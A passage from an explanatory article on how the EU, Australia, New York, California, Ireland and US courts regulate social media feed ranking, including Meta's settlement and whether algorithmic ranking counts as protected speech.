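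Analysts told Pearlman that platforms had found ways around the requirement, such as making the option hard to find. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. Australia's focus on the default feed is meant to prevent the same thing.

The act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. On that basis, the European Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, so it treated the ranking as one part of a larger design. After a preliminary finding, the company can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

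### Feeds for minors in New York and California

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that let minors stay on social media platforms but restrict how companies rank posts for them. A company needs a parent's consent to give a minor an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects or orders posts using information about the user. Without consent, the minor can still search, message friends and see posts from followed accounts. New York also forbids companies from making the rest of the service worse for a child because a parent refused consent.

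These laws separate the ranking from the service more clearly than Australia's do, but they identify a bad ranking by the data it uses rather than its effects. A feed that used a teenager's survey answers to find posts she would still value the next day would probably count as addictive, while a chronological feed full of engagement bait would not.

New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. The same month, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block California's restrictions on feeds but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Under the ruling, companies can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to their own feeds. Starting in January 2027, California's law requires companies to check users' ages instead of acting only when they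 know that a user is a minor.

In Ireland, People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025* (2026) would be stricter, but it is not law. It would ban recommender algorithms on video-sharing platforms for anyone under 18 or of unknown age, and would allow algorithms based on profiling for adults only if they opt in.

| Rule | Who decides | What lawmakers treat as the problem |
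|---|---|---|
| Australia's age limit | Parliament | The service, for under-16s |
| "My Feed, My Way" | Each user | Users' lack of control over the feed |
| EU option without profiling | Each user | Having no alternative to profiling |
| New York and California | Parents | Personalised ranking, for minors |
| Irish bill | Parliament for minors, adults for themselves | Recommendation, especially when personalised |

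All of these rules offer or impose less personalisation. None requires a feed ranked by what users would endorse on reflection, and such a rule would be hard to write because nobody can measure reflective preference directly. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia instead suggest separating the social network from the mechanism that ranks its content. People could keep their accounts and friends but choose among feeds built by universities, news organisations or communities, as they already can on Bluesky. Outsiders could then compete to reduce the ranking shortfall, though most people would probably still use the default feed.

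### How US plaintiffs separate design from speech

In the United States, Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs therefore argue that the product itself injured them through features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications, regardless of the posts it carried.

The argument works better for some features than for others. In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing many of these cases, assessed the complaints feature by feature. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, because a company could fix those without changing what it publishes. But she ruled that Section 230 blocked product-defect claims over the lack of default time limits and over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. Changing the ranking changes which posts people see,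 so a complaint about ranking is hard to separate from a complaint about publishing.

Plaintiffs have nevertheless won cases in 2026. The Los Angeles trial at which Mark Zuckerberg testified ended in March with a $6 million award. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube had designed platforms that are dangerous for young people. Because the case concerned several features, the verdict doesn't show how much of the harm jurors attributed to the ranking. In New Mexico, a judge found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis, ordered it to pay $567 million and told it to change its apps. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

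The largest case settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. The states had accused Meta of misleading the public about risks, using features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay the states about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus $5.3 billion if TikTok and YouTube match the additional amount and adopt similar limits, according to Scientific American.

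The settlement requires Meta to set a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both on by default. Meta must also hide like counts and silence notifications during school hours. On ranking, it must offer teenagers a chronological feed. The privacy group EPIC notes that parents can make this feed the default, but otherwise a teenager has to switch to it.

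The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) welcomes the changes but objects that Meta will still earn its money by holding young people's attention. That is largely true of the ranking, since the settlement's feed option leaves Meta free to tune its standard feed for engagement. The time limit weakens the incentive somewhat, because a more compelling feed gets Meta no more time from a teenager who has used up the two hours. But the limit also applies to time well spent, so a teenager could lose half an hour with a support group as easily as half an hour of videos they would have regretted.

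### Is ranking protected expression?

Companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories. If so, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can require of a feed. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own content standards to a feed, but expressly left open whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to how users behave. The Ninth Circuit relied on that open question when it let California's restrictions stand, because whether a personalised feed expresses anything depends on how it works.

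Engagement-based ranking fits both descriptions. When the system predicts that a commuter will reply to an insult, the company isn't expressing a view of the insult. The weight given to replies is more like an editorial decision, because someone at the company chose it, but a company that sets the weight only to bring people back may not be trying to say anything. A company that demotes abuse or promotes reliable news has a stronger claim that its ranking is speech, though it weakens that claim if it tells the public that its algorithm only gives people what they want.

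A platform that successfully argues its ranking is its own expression could lose protection from lawsuits over it. In 2024, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that if TikTok's recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect the company from being sued over them, because the section covers only other people's speech. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in 2025, treating the arrangement of posts as part of the publishing that Section 230 protects. Until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, a plaintiff's chances of challenging a ranking depend partly on where they sue.

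The free-expression argument also affects what regulators can achieve. Calvert records the criticism that a legislature could not constitutionally impose some of the changes Meta accepted, so a settlement can go further than a law. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that American officials raised similar concerns about Australia's plans, objecting in particular to possible "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems".

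The objection is weaker against "My Feed, My Way", which removes no posts and lets anyone keep the recommendations. It applies more to the general duty to prevent harm, because a company unsure of what counts as harmful may demote lawful posts as a precaution. A law ordering platforms to rank posts by what is good for people would be even more open to the objection, since officials would have to decide which posts are good for people.
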